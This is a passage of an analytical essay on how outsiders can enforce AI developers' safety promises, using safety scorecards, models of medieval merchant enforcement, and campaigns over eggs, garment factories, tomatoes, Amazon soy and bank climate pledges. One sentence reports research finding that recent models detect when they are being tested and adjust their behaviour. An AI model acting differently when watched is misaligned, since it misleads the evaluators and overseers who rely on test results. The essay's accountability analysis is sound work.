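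The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they required each company to publish a document by a deadline. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen signatories shortly after the 10 February 2025 deadline. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Anthropic got the best grade, a B−, and six companies got an F. The ITU, a United Nations agency, repeated the finding in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), counting six companies that complied, four that partly complied and six that fell short.

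The Midas Project also runs Watchtower, a continuing record of changes to safety policies and suspected violations. Some entries show that even a numerical rule can be disputed. xAI, which makes the Grok models, had published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later Grok model scored 49%, just under the limit.

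The broadest scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine developers on evidence organised under 37 indicators in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause if their models approached danger thresholds.

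A reader might expect such a finding to lower those four developers' scores. The table compares their results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December.

| Developer | Overall score, Dec 2025 | Overall score, July 2026 | Safety framework grade, Dec 2025 | Safety framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
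| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C− |

Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026, between the two editions. Its overall score barely moved, and the grade for its safety framework went up, although one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The comparison is rough, because the panel gained a member and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. Reviewers also liked parts of the new framework, including outside reviews of its risk reports. But a developer that cared only about its grade could conclude that withdrawing its best-known promise had done it no harm. An overall grade helps customers choose between developers, but anyone who wants to punish broken promises needs a separate record of them.

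The Axios article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* raises the objection that the panel leans towards people worried about catastrophic AI risk. The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against that risk, and several reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, whose customers can add their own safety controls. These are fair points about the grades, especially since the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see whether the more worried reviewers graded more harshly. But they do little to weaken the finding about pause commitments, which anyone can check by comparing the old documents with the new ones.

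### What outsiders cannot see

All of these scorecards rely heavily on what developers choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also sends developers a survey, but only five of the nine answered it in 2026.

The largest gap concerns models that a developer uses internally before releasing them, or never releases. Anthropic's old pause commitment applied to training, which outsiders cannot observe. According to the institute, OpenAI was the only developer to explain how outside testing related to internal use, and it disclosed that the testers finished only after the model had been broadly used inside the company for a time. That is too late if the main danger is what staff or other AI systems can do with the model inside the company.

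Outsiders also know little about test conditions. A weak result may mean that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that the testers did not try hard to bring it out. Some developers pay their outside testers, and the terms on which testers may publish are often unclear. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, adds that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. A developer could therefore publish all its test results in good faith and still mislead readers about how its model behaves in ordinary use.

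Even a public release can leave outsiders unsure which model they are using. In February 2026 Google updated Gemini's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher took this as a sign that users had been using an unannounced model.

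Private deployments are even harder to track, sometimes for the developer too. When journalists pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he admitted that he did not know how the system had been used.

In the developer's condition, q is close to 1 for a missed publication deadline but may be close to zero for a breach inside the company. Legally required disclosure could narrow the difference. Until then, critics have reason to press for promises they can check, though a developer may respond with promises that are easy to check because they contain so little. Gallagher accuses Anthropic of doing this in the Frontier Compliance Framework it published for California's SB 53. The framework defines levels of risk without tying them to binding safeguards, so an auditor would probably find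 that the company had followed it.

### Why people leave it to others

Even when nobody disputes the evidence, everyone may wait for someone else to act. If a boycott persuades a developer to restore a safety promise, people who kept their subscriptions benefit as much as people who cancelled. Benefiting from a sanction while leaving others to carry it out is called free riding. The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that large groups seldom overcome it through shared interest alone. They usually need a way to compel members to contribute, or a reward that only contributors receive.

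The problem affects monitoring as well as punishment. Somebody has to read a long safety report closely enough to notice a missing test, and an employee who documents a breach may lose their job, while everyone shares the benefits.

### How merchants dealt with it

Medieval merchants often had to trust strangers whom they might never meet again. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how they might have managed it. Every trader has a new partner for each deal. An honest deal earns each trader 1, and a trader who cheats an honest partner earns more. If everyone knew everyone else's record, the cheat's next partner could punish him on the victim's behalf. Without records, no future partner will know what he did, so he has no reason to be honest.

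The model then adds a judge, known as a law merchant, who cannot seize goods but keeps a list of traders with unpaid judgments. Before a deal, each trader pays him a fee to learn whether the other is on the list. If neither is, they deal honestly. A trader whose partner cheats can pay to complain, and the judge awards damages if the complaint is sound. If the cheat refuses to pay, his name stays on the list and nobody will deal honestly with him again.

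Traders would still prefer to skip the fee and let others check, so the rules give them private reasons to pay. Only a trader who checked beforehand can bring a complaint, and partners treat a trader who did not check as they would a cheat.

This arrangement can deter cheating even when the temptation is strong. In one of the paper's examples, an honest deal earns a trader 1 and cheating earns 7. Checking a partner costs 1/3, a complaint costs 3, and half of any damages is lost in the transfer. After the cost of checking, a trader expects to earn 2/3 in each future round, and with a discount factor of 0.9, all those rounds together are worth 6 today. A judgment that costs the cheat 6 cancels his gain, and he is just willing to pay it to keep trading.

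Historians dispute whether such judges existed at the Champagne fairs, the French trading fairs that partly inspired the model. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions enforced contracts there. A column that Naked Capitalism reprinted as *Medieval Champagne Fairs Lessons for Development* (2015) mentions a dedicated public court. This criticism doesn't undermine the reasoning about lists, but it makes the fairs poor evidence that traders ever made such a system work without a state.

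The merchant guild is a closer parallel to people confronting an AI developer, because its opponent was one powerful party. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) study rulers who promised foreign merchants protection and later had reason to break their word. A ruler would hardly notice the loss of one merchant, so the merchants had to stay away together. But an embargo made trade more profitable for anyone who ignored it, and the ruler could offer such people special terms, just as a developer facing a boycott can offer discounts to the customers who stay. The embargo worked when the guild could force its members to join.

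Michihiro Kandori (1989), whose result Milgrom and colleagues summarise, showed that a community can sometimes keep its members honest without any records. Members have reason not to cheat because cheating spreads. A victim stops dealing honestly with others, who then do the same, until the breakdown reaches the original cheat. Kandori considered this system brittle, because a small disturbance can cause the same collapse. Something similar happens when one developer breaks a promise and the public stops believing all developers. This needs no organiser, but it also punishes the developers that kept their promises.

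| | Shared record | Rule for what counts as a breach | Penalty for people who do not join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law merchant | The judge's list of unpaid judgments | The judge's ruling | Others will not deal honestly with them, and they cannot complain |
| Merchant guild | The guild's notice of an embargo | The guild's decision | Punishment by the guild |
| Kandori's community | None | Each member's own experience | Honest trade collapses for everyone |
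| Critics of AI developers | Trackers, scorecards and developers' own change logs | None that all accept | Almost none |

### What critics of AI developers lack

Critics have plenty of records because one organisation can produce them for everyone to use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), for instance, compares the twelve developers that had published safety frameworks by December 2025. Wang and colleagues cite a study of an older index, which scored technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights, as evidence that such scores give social movements useful information.

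But nobody has the authority to decide what a record proves. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it rated the model highly capable in cybersecurity. Under its framework, that rating appeared to require safeguards against the model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic, concluded the wording was clear. As Gallagher points out, no independent body could settle the question before the model's release. Potential supporters of a sanction had to judge for themselves or trust a critic.

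*AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a Just Security article by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, proposes outside bodies that could make binding decisions about AI companies. The board already makes binding decisions about what Meta removes from its platforms, although Meta created it and is its only funder. A developer would have to agree to this, and one about to break a promise probably would not.

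The merchants' judge needed much less, only that traders consulted his list. Campaign groups could set up a small panel to hear both sides of an alleged breach, rule on it, and set a deadline for the developer to put things right. It would then publish a list of the rulings that developers had ignored. The panel would need members whom large customers trust as well as campaigners, and it would have to rule for the developer when the evidence pointed that way. Rulings on promises that developers had openly withdrawn would remain contentious, but a rule agreed in advance would make them easier, for example that a promise stays in force for a year after the developer announces its removal.

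It is harder to create the missing penalty for people who don't take part. A union can discipline members who break a strike, and a profession can make life awkward for colleagues who ignore its norms, but a customer boycott has no similar penalty.

### Pledges that depend on others

A conditional pledge is a promise to act that takes effect only if enough other people make the same promise. It lets people join a sanction without the risk of acting alone.

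Suppose 200 firms use a developer's model, and the developer would restore a safety promise if 100 of them left. Leaving would cost each firm $30,000, and each values the restored promise at $100,000. If 100 leave together, each gains a net $70,000. A firm that leaves alone loses $30,000 and changes nothing, so all the firms stay.

Now an organiser asks the firms to pledge to leave if at least 100 firms have signed by a certain date. Each firm's gain depends on how many others sign.

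| Other firms that sign | This firm's gain if it signs | This firm's gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 98 or fewer | $0 | $0 |
| Exactly 99 | $70,000 | $0 |
| 100 or more | $70,000 | $100,000 |

A firm that signs never loses more than it gains, so it no longer has to fear acting alone. But free riding is a problem again in the last row, where the firm does better by staying while the others leave. With these numbers, signing is worthwhile only if the firm thinks the chance that exactly 99 others will sign is at least three sevenths of the chance that 100 or more will.

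The organiser could invite only 100 firms and require all of them to sign. Every signature would then be decisive, but one refusal would stop the pledge from taking effect. A gentler method is to publish the signatories' names once the pledge takes effect. If the resulting goodwill from staff and customers were worth more than $30,000 to a firm, signing would be the better choice in every row where the pledge succeeds.

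Signatories must also keep their word once the pledge takes effect. If exactly 100 have signed, each knows that the plan fails if it stays, so each has good reason to leave. If 130 have signed, any one of them can stay and hope that the others leave, and the threat fails if more than 30 do this. Deposits would help, because a firm that would forfeit a $40,000 deposit by staying would save money by leaving. They would in effect give the organiser the power that a guild had over its members.

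The number of signatures also affects how seriously the developer takes the threat. A pledge with 95 of the 100 signatures it needs makes a sanction look likely, while one that stalls at 20 shows that the critics are weak. Organisers can partly avoid revealing weak support by keeping the total private until it reaches the threshold. One proposal is for AI researchers to make a similar pledge, promising to refuse certain work if enough of their colleagues do too.

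Developers have made conditional offers of their own. By July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced models, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that each offer depended on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical terms that outsiders could verify. None defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. Without those details, nobody can establish that a pause is due or show that a developer has failed to honour its offer.

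## Campaigns that made companies in other industries keep promises

Campaigners against food, clothing and finance companies also had no independent body to judge whether companies had broken their promises, and no way to penalise supporters who didn't take part. Some still won promises and got companies to keep them, usually by relying on penalties imposed by buyers or under contracts. Others won promises that lasted for years but collapsed when somebody more powerful began to punish companies for keeping them.

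### Cage-free eggs

Since about 2015, animal welfare groups such as the Humane League have asked restaurants, grocers, hotels and food manufacturers to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a fixed date, most often 2025. A group usually approaches a company privately first. If the company refuses, the group targets it with petitions, protests and embarrassing publicity until it agrees, then moves on to another. According to the Midas Project, whose founder came from animal advocacy, the groups began by persuading local restaurants to drop foie gras and worked up to McDonald's. Each win made the next threat more believable, as the chain store model would predict.

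Keeping a cage-free pledge is fairly cheap for a restaurant chain because it modestly raises the price of one ingredient. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a research summary for animal advocates, gives American egg producers' estimate that cage-free housing costs at least 8% to 19% more than cages.

Campaigners threaten companies with the loss of customers. In a survey of shoppers at a large American grocery chain, 46% said they would definitely or probably shop elsewhere if the store broke a cage-free promise. The true share is surely lower, since another study found that 55% of consumers would pay nothing extra for cage-free eggs. But if switching to cage-free eggs costs a grocer less than losing 1% of its shoppers, the campaigners need only a small fraction of that 46% to actually leave.

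The evidence that campaigns caused the pledges is good but not conclusive. Founders Pledge, a charity adviser, found in 2018 that many large companies made pledges right after a campaign against them, that companies often announced pledges jointly with the campaigners, and that few pledges were made when no campaigns were running. Faunalytics cautions that nobody has a full record of which companies campaigners targeted, when, and with what tactics, so other causes are hard to rule out.

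Getting companies to keep the promises took longer, an average of more than six years for leading American restaurant and convenience store chains. The campaigners publish lists of the companies that have finished. By their count, companies have kept 92% of pledges due by 2024, up from 89% a year earlier (Sarfas, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*).

More than 1,000 pledges, about 40% of the world's total, fell due in 2025. By February 2026, companies had fulfilled 64% of pledges due by 2025, according to the campaigners' tracker Chicken Watch. That figure includes the older pledges, which companies had mostly kept. If about as many pledges fell due before 2025 as in 2025, companies had fulfilled only about 35% of those due in 2025.

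None of the 37 American egg producers in an industry survey expected a lasting shortage of cage-free eggs in 2025 or 2026, though companies blame shortages and prices for missing their pledges. Other obstacles are harder to overcome. *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* (Mukha, 2026) reports that most businesses in China that promised cage-free eggs by 2025 have not delivered. Hotel chains have trouble getting franchisees, who buy their own eggs, to switch. Faunalytics' *Cage-Free Hotel Pledges Mean Little Without Strong Regulation* puts cage-free sourcing at franchised hotels 20 to 50 percentage points below the rate at hotels the brand manages.

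The fulfilment rates also count every company equally, so a small bakery weighs as much as a supermarket chain. Government figures on hens avoid this problem. On 1 July 2026, the United States had 148.8 million cage-free laying hens (US Department of Agriculture [USDA], 2026) out of 312 million hens laying eggs for eating (USDA, *Chickens and Eggs*, 2026). That is about 48%, up from 6% in 2015. A researcher cited by Faunalytics estimated that 75% of hens had to be cage-free by 2025 for American companies to keep all their promises.

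The campaigns cannot be credited with the whole rise, because ten American states have restricted cages or the sale of eggs from caged hens. Rethink Priorities' *The impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on animal welfare standards* tries to separate the effects of pledges and laws, using data on 44 countries over 13 years. On average, each additional pledge raised a country's cage-free share by 0.035 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.06. At that rate, the 16 pledges that Canadian food businesses made in 2017 would move about 147,000 hens out of cages. The researchers, who planned the study while at the Humane League's research arm, have moderate confidence in the estimate. The American rise of 42 points would have taken 1,200 pledges at the same rate, roughly half of all those in the world. American companies are larger than average, so their pledges probably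 have more effect, but the laws must account for much of the rise.

*As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026) lists Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods among the manufacturers that removed their cage-free egg policies, stopped reporting and missed the 2025 deadline, while Hershey and Campbell's completed the switch. In its petition *TELL CORPORATE EXECS*, the Humane League accuses six global brands, including Unilever and Aldi Süd, of abandoning their pledges.

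The grocery chain Kroger also missed its 2025 deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. In June 2026, the Humane League escalated its national campaign against Harris Teeter, a more expensive chain that Kroger owns (*Kroger-Owned Premium Grocer, Harris Teeter, Faces National Pressure and Public Accountability Campaign*, 2026). Targeting Harris Teeter makes sense if shoppers who pay premium prices care more about how hens live. A group formed only to win the original promises would not have been around ten years later to run this campaign.

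The same groups have had much less success with a promise about chickens raised for meat. The Better Chicken Commitment requires more space, better housing, less painful slaughter, slower-growing breeds and outside audits. Companies had fulfilled only 6% of the pledges due by 2025, and 76% of the companies with such pledges had not reported any progress. Meeting the standard adds 6% to 22% to the cost per bird, close to the figure for eggs, so cost per bird does not explain the gap. But chicken is often the main ingredient of a meal, the promise has five parts, and producers resist the slower-growing breeds. Companies can meet the cheaper requirements and leave out the one on breeds.

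### Garment factories in Bangladesh

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors for Western clothing brands had inspected factories in the building but had not checked whether it was structurally safe. The year before, a fire in Karachi killed more than 250 workers at a factory that had received a respected safety certificate a few weeks earlier. The industry usually responded to criticism with voluntary audits like these. The results were mostly confidential, and brands faced no penalty for ignoring them.

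Within weeks, global unions and labour campaigners persuaded the brands to sign the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. H&M, the largest buyer of Bangladeshi clothes and the campaign's main target, was the first big brand to agree, and others quickly followed. More than 200 brands eventually joined, covering about 1,600 factories. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their findings. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and all of them had to stop ordering from any factory that refused to make them. Campaigners estimated that repairs across the country would add less than ten cents to the cost of a garment.

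The brands also agreed that the unions could take any brand that neglected its duties to a committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives, and then to arbitration that national courts would enforce. The unions brought two such cases in 2016, and both brands settled, one of them for more than $2 million.

By the end of the decade, factories had fixed about nine in ten of the hazards the engineers found in their first inspections. But Gap and Walmart, which declined to sign, had helped set up a rival body with weaker legal duties and no union control, and it reported a similar rate of repairs. Its members also stopped buying from factories that refused to make repairs. So the threat of lost orders was probably the main reason factories made repairs, and the contract mattered mainly because it kept the brands from gradually withdrawing.

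When the first agreement ran out in 2018, Bangladeshi factory owners and the courts pushed to end the foreign inspections. In 2020 a local body with factory owners on its board took over the inspections. The unions still had enough influence over the brands to win a new binding agreement in 2021, which later spread to Pakistan.

### Florida tomatoes

Public anger had almost no effect on Florida tomato growers because shoppers did not know who grew their tomatoes. In the 1990s the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation, held strikes and a hunger strike against the growers but gained little. In 2001 it instead targeted Taco Bell, which bought the tomatoes and had a brand to protect.

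Taco Bell was a secondary target, a company that campaigners press because it can press the real target. The pickers asked it to pay them an extra penny per pound and to buy only from growers who followed a code of conduct. The penny would cost a restaurant little, but it would add 32 cents to the roughly 50 cents that pickers earned for a 32-pound bucket. Students helped remove Taco Bell from about twenty schools and universities, and its parent company agreed to the demands in 2005. McDonald's and Burger King later did the same.

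The growers' trade association then threatened a $100,000 fine for any member that passed on the extra penny. Several large buyers had signed by the time it dropped its opposition in 2010, and the Fair Food Program soon covered more than 90% of Florida's tomato production. Under the programme, a dedicated monitoring body audits farms and runs a 24-hour complaint line for workers. If a grower is guilty of forced labour, or fails to correct other serious abuses, the participating buyers' contracts require them to stop buying from it.

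This arrangement meets the condition that a punisher must prefer to act. One grower's tomatoes are much like another's, so a restaurant chain loses almost nothing by switching growers, and it would break its contract if it didn't. The grower may lose most of its market. The punishment depended on the anger of students and churchgoers only until the chain signed the contract.

The same method has not worked on every buyer. Wendy's refused to join for years, even after the workers began boycotting it in 2016, and bought its tomatoes elsewhere.

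### The Amazon soy pact

The soy moratorium looked equally successful for most of two decades. In 2006 Greenpeace accused McDonald's of selling chicken fed on soy from cleared rainforest, and McDonald's and other European buyers pressed the traders who supplied them. The traders promised to stop buying soy from newly cleared land in the Amazon. The cut-off date for clearing eventually became July 2008.

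To check compliance with the Amazon soy moratorium, traders used satellites to detect new clearings, matched these with farm registry data, and stopped buying from the farms responsible, according to NewsNation's *Brazil soy industry’s exit from moratorium on using Amazon land*. Independent auditors reviewed the traders' supplier lists every year. Between 2009 and 2022, deforestation fell by 69% in the municipalities monitored under the moratorium, while the area under soy in the Amazon rose by 344%, mostly on old cattle pasture.

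Government policy also changed in those years, so the pact deserves only part of the credit. *End of soy moratorium could add 1.4m hectares to Amazon deforestation* (Bouças, 2026) describes a study in *Science* that estimated the pact reduced soy-related clearing by 35% in its first decade, saving 1.8 million hectares of forest. Some of the study's researchers work for Greenpeace and WWF-Brazil, which had a stake in the result.

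Brazilian law lets Amazon farmers clear up to 20% of their land, and the pact punished them for doing so. Growers resented this and complained to state politicians. Mato Grosso, the leading soy state, passed a law ending tax benefits for companies in the pact from 1 January 2026, and Rondônia, Tocantins and Maranhão passed similar laws. *STF julga regra que tirou tradings com R$ 4,7 bilhões da Moratória* (Machado da Costa, 2026) links the traders that left to 4.7 billion reais, apparently in tax benefits. The traders' lobby, Abiove, and many of its members told Mato Grosso's government in January that they were quitting, and Reuters' *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact* calls the tax change a key factor.

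On 12 August 2026 Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that both the pact and the state laws against it were constitutional. *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (Sá Pessoa, 2026) notes that Abiove welcomed the ruling while speaking of the pact in the past tense. The court also ended the pending lawsuits and antitrust proceedings over the pact, according to O Tempo's *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja na Justiça* (2026). In the antitrust proceedings, growers had accused the traders of acting as a cartel. The study in *Science* found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received inside and outside the pact's area, which weakens that accusation.

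The *Science* study projects that the pact's end could add 1.4 million hectares of deforestation by 2035. Growers reply that deforestation alerts fell by 37.5% between August 2025 and May 2026, as the pact was falling apart. It is too early to tell whether the pact's end will increase deforestation, because farmers decide where to clear over several years and the federal government was enforcing the law more strictly while alerts fell.

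European retailers urged the traders to stay in the pact, but China, the largest buyer of Brazilian soy, in July accepted Brazil's own environmental law as the standard for its imports. The state laws gave the traders much more to gain from breaking the promise, and the buyers who had started the pact were not prepared to increase the penalty by as much.

### Banks and net zero

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance fell apart faster because its members had always faced little penalty for breaking their commitments. Banks founded it in 2021 with United Nations backing and promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050, with interim targets for 2030. At its height it had more than 140 members. Each bank set its own targets, and the harshest penalty for missing them was removal from the membership list.

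Republican politicians in the United States accused members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance of colluding against oil and gas companies, and some states threatened to withhold business from them. Goldman Sachs left in December 2024, and the other five of the six largest American banks had left by early January 2025. Canadian and Japanese banks followed. In April the remaining members loosened the requirement that they aim to limit warming to 1.5°C, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left over the summer. In October 2025 the alliance voted to shut down.

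A bank that kept the promise was sure to suffer politically, while one that left faced a few days of criticism from environmental groups, most of whose members were not important clients. Each departure also made the next one easier, since critics had to divide their attention and the remaining banks looked more exposed.

The cartel accusation is a concern for anyone hoping that AI developers will promise to pause together. A promise that binds all competitors solves the problem of rivals racing ahead, but it closely resembles an agreement to restrict output, and opponents can attack it as one even if they would lose in court.

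### What the successes had in common

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Who could punish a breach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cage-free eggs | 8–19% more to produce one ingredient | Campaign groups, through publicity | 64% of pledges due by 2025 fulfilled by February 2026 |
| Better Chicken Commitment | 6–22% more to produce a main ingredient | The same groups | 6% fulfilled |
| Bangladesh Accord | Under ten cents a garment | Unions, through arbitration, and brands, by dropping factories | About nine in ten first-round hazards fixed |
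| Fair Food Program | About a penny per pound | Buyers, under contract | Over 90% of Florida production covered |
| Soy moratorium | Forgone purchases, and later tax benefits | Traders, by refusing to buy | Held for nearly two decades, ended January 2026 |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Forgone lending and political retaliation | Nobody with much to threaten | Closed October 2025 |

The successful promises cost companies much less to keep than breaking them would have. Outsiders could also check whether companies were keeping them. An engineer, for example, can tell whether a factory has a fire door. These two advantages are not enough to make a promise last, because the soy pact had both until the states made it more expensive to keep.

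It also helped that those imposing the penalty could take their business elsewhere. Restaurants could buy from other tomato growers, brands could use other factories, and shoppers could go to other grocers. Each campaign had an organisation whose paid staff kept working on it for years after the public lost interest. The strongest arrangements added a contract, so the organisation had less need to keep reviving public anger.

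Cage-free egg pledges have no such contract, so campaigners must threaten each company again at its deadline. More than 1,000 of these deadlines fall in the same year.

### Copying the campaigns for AI safety

In 2023 a researcher who had studied several social movements proposed that AI safety groups copy the egg campaigns. Animal advocates had won about 3,000 corporate policies in a decade, while work on AI was mostly done by expert institutes that politely advised developers and small protest groups that demanded a halt. The researcher wanted permanent organisations to fill the gap by pressing particular companies for particular changes, first in friendly meetings and then, if those failed, through public pressure.

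A campaigner who had recently left the Humane League welcomed the idea but doubted that it would transfer to AI. In his experience, a company gives in when it expects the campaign to cost at least as much as meeting the demand. Switching to cage-free eggs costs a small, limited amount, but the losses from falling behind in AI might be unlimited. He pointed out that Microsoft's release of a chatbot in its search engine had alarmed Google even though Google held over 90% of the search market.

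A hypothetical restaurant chain makes $500 million a year in profit and spends $20 million a year on eggs. Cage-free eggs would cost it 15% more, or $3 million a year. A campaign that drove away 1% of its customers would cost it about $5 million a year in profit, so it would give in.

Suppose a developer earns $5 billion a quarter from its customers, and keeping a promise to delay a new model by one quarter would cost it $1.5 billion. With a quarterly discount factor of 0.9, a campaign would have to drive away 3% of its customers for good to remove the incentive to break the promise. That would be difficult but perhaps possible. The campaign would have to threaten a larger loss if the delay also sent customers to a rival. If a rival permanently took 10% of the developer's customers from the next quarter, the total cost of the delay would rise to $6 billion, and the campaign would have to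 drive away 12%.

The proposal's author answered that the race could also work in campaigners' favour. If a few months' lead is valuable, then threatening to delay a developer by a few months is powerful. The former campaigner found this persuasive and became less sure of his objection. The argument is sound, but it depends on campaigners having a way to slow a developer. Petitions and bad headlines do not delay a training run. A court order or the loss of key staff or computing capacity might, but those are different sanctions that other people would have to impose.

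His other worry was that nobody could say exactly what to ask for. AI companies happily promise to "care about safety", as food companies promise to care about animals, but avoid promises specific enough for anyone to show they were broken. Animal groups faced this problem with slower-growing chickens, because nobody yet knew which breeds were best, so they asked companies to commit to whichever breeds a named certifier approved after finishing its research. A developer could similarly promise to run every test that a trusted outside body approves. The problem has eased since 2023, because developers have published safety frameworks with thresholds and deadlines that campaigners can hold them to.

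The Midas Project tried the egg model on AI companies. Its first major campaign asked Cognition, a start-up that sells the AI coding agent Devin, to publish a safety policy based on testing for risks, as leading developers had done. Cognition had published none and did not answer the group's emails. One critic objected that Cognition mostly built on other companies' models, so the greater dangers lay elsewhere. The Midas Project's founder largely agreed, but said that larger targets probably take more resources to beat, and that Cognition was too small to ignore the campaign. He also wanted to build support and a reputation before taking on the biggest companies, as the animal groups had done, though he admitted that AI left less time for this.

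Another commenter doubted that campaigners could hurt a company that sells mainly to other businesses. The founder replied that animal groups had done best against such companies, the caterers that supply hospitals and universities, because one institution moving a multi-million-dollar contract matters more than thousands of diners. The tomato workers used the same method, which suggests that a developer's large customers, if they can switch easily, are better secondary targets than the general public.

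### Why a promise to delay is harder to enforce

A company's promise to buy only cage-free eggs gets cheaper to keep as other companies keep theirs, because farmers build more cage-free barns and competitors no longer gain an advantage from buying eggs from caged hens. An AI developer's promise to delay a model gets harder to keep when other developers ignore theirs. The promise also applies when a delay would hurt the developer most, because its model is either ahead of its rivals' or about to fall behind them.

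If a grocer finishes switching to cage-free eggs in 2028 instead of 2025, hens spend three more years in cages, but campaigners can still win most of what they wanted by keeping up the pressure. If an AI developer promised to hold back a dangerous model until its safeguards were ready and releases it anyway, pressure a year later cannot undo the year in which the model was available without them. If the developer has published the model's weights, it cannot withdraw the model. Campaigners therefore have to make their threat believable before the release, when they have no missed deadline to point to.

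There are also too few AI developers for campaigners to start with a series of easy wins, as they usually do, and the promise to delay matters most at the leading developer.

Promises with a known and limited cost look much more like the egg pledges. Examples are publishing a safety report on the day of release and giving outside testers a fixed number of weeks with a model, as long as the testing runs alongside work the developer would do anyway. A campaign of ordinary size could plausibly make either promise cheaper to keep than to break.

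## Bad publicity and customer boycotts

Egg campaigners threatened to drive customers away, and a grocer that gave in never learned how many would have left. Campaigners can make the same threat against an AI developer. Most users can easily switch, because several companies offer similar chatbots and anyone can try one for free. At the end of February 2026, many ChatGPT users set out to leave, and what happened over the following months is the best evidence so far of what such a boycott can achieve.

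### Lost sales and worried investors

Bad publicity can cost a company money even if every customer stays. Investors may expect trouble and sell, partners may put off a deal, and employees may look for other jobs. In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, King (2011) distinguishes market disruption, which directly damages a company's revenue and capital, from mediated disruption, which damages its image, usually through the press. He found that the two were connected in American boycotts from 1990 to 2005, with boycotts that stayed in the news continuing to push down the share price.

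Coverage also seems to affect which boycotts succeed. King (2008) studied boycotts reported in major American newspapers in the same period and found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received heavy media attention. The attention had more effect on companies whose reputations had recently fallen. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) gives figures from his later work on 133 boycotts of 177 companies. About a quarter of the boycotts won a concession. The target's share price fell by an average of half a percent after the announcement, and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage if the boycott lasted. Companies that ranked high on *Fortune*'s list of admired firms attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as unranked ones, and King thought they did best to concede early.

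These figures probably overstate how effective boycotts are, because the sample includes only boycotts that national newspapers covered. Editors may also give more space to a boycott that already looks likely to win, in which case coverage is partly a result of success.

Protests move share prices too, though not by much. The *New York Times* reported 342 protests against listed American companies between 1962 and 1990. Over the 26 days around each protest, the target's shares did about 1% worse on average than the general market would predict. Excluding protests that coincided with other company news, such as an earnings announcement, the gap was 0.4%. Protests about workers or consumers cut returns by a further 4 to 5.5 percentage points. Neither the size of the crowd nor an accompanying boycott made a detectable difference. Each extra paragraph of newspaper coverage cut returns by another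 0.1 percentage points, but companies that had been in the paper often during the previous year lost less, probably because investors already knew about their faults.

By this reasoning, AI developers are well protected, because the press writes about them constantly and one more protest adds little to what investors know. A broken safety promise is also hard to present as a complaint about workers or consumers, unless users believe they are in danger themselves. At the time of the ChatGPT boycott, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares that could fall. But both were raising enormous sums for computing, so they had good reason to care what investors thought.

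### Why sales usually hold up

*Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022), the most detailed study of a boycott's effect on sales, uses household purchase records to measure how a boycott and a counter-campaign affected Goya, which sells Latin American food in the United States. Latino leaders called for the boycott after Goya's chief executive, Robert Unanue, praised President Trump at the White House in July 2020. Trump's supporters responded with a "buycott", a campaign to buy more.

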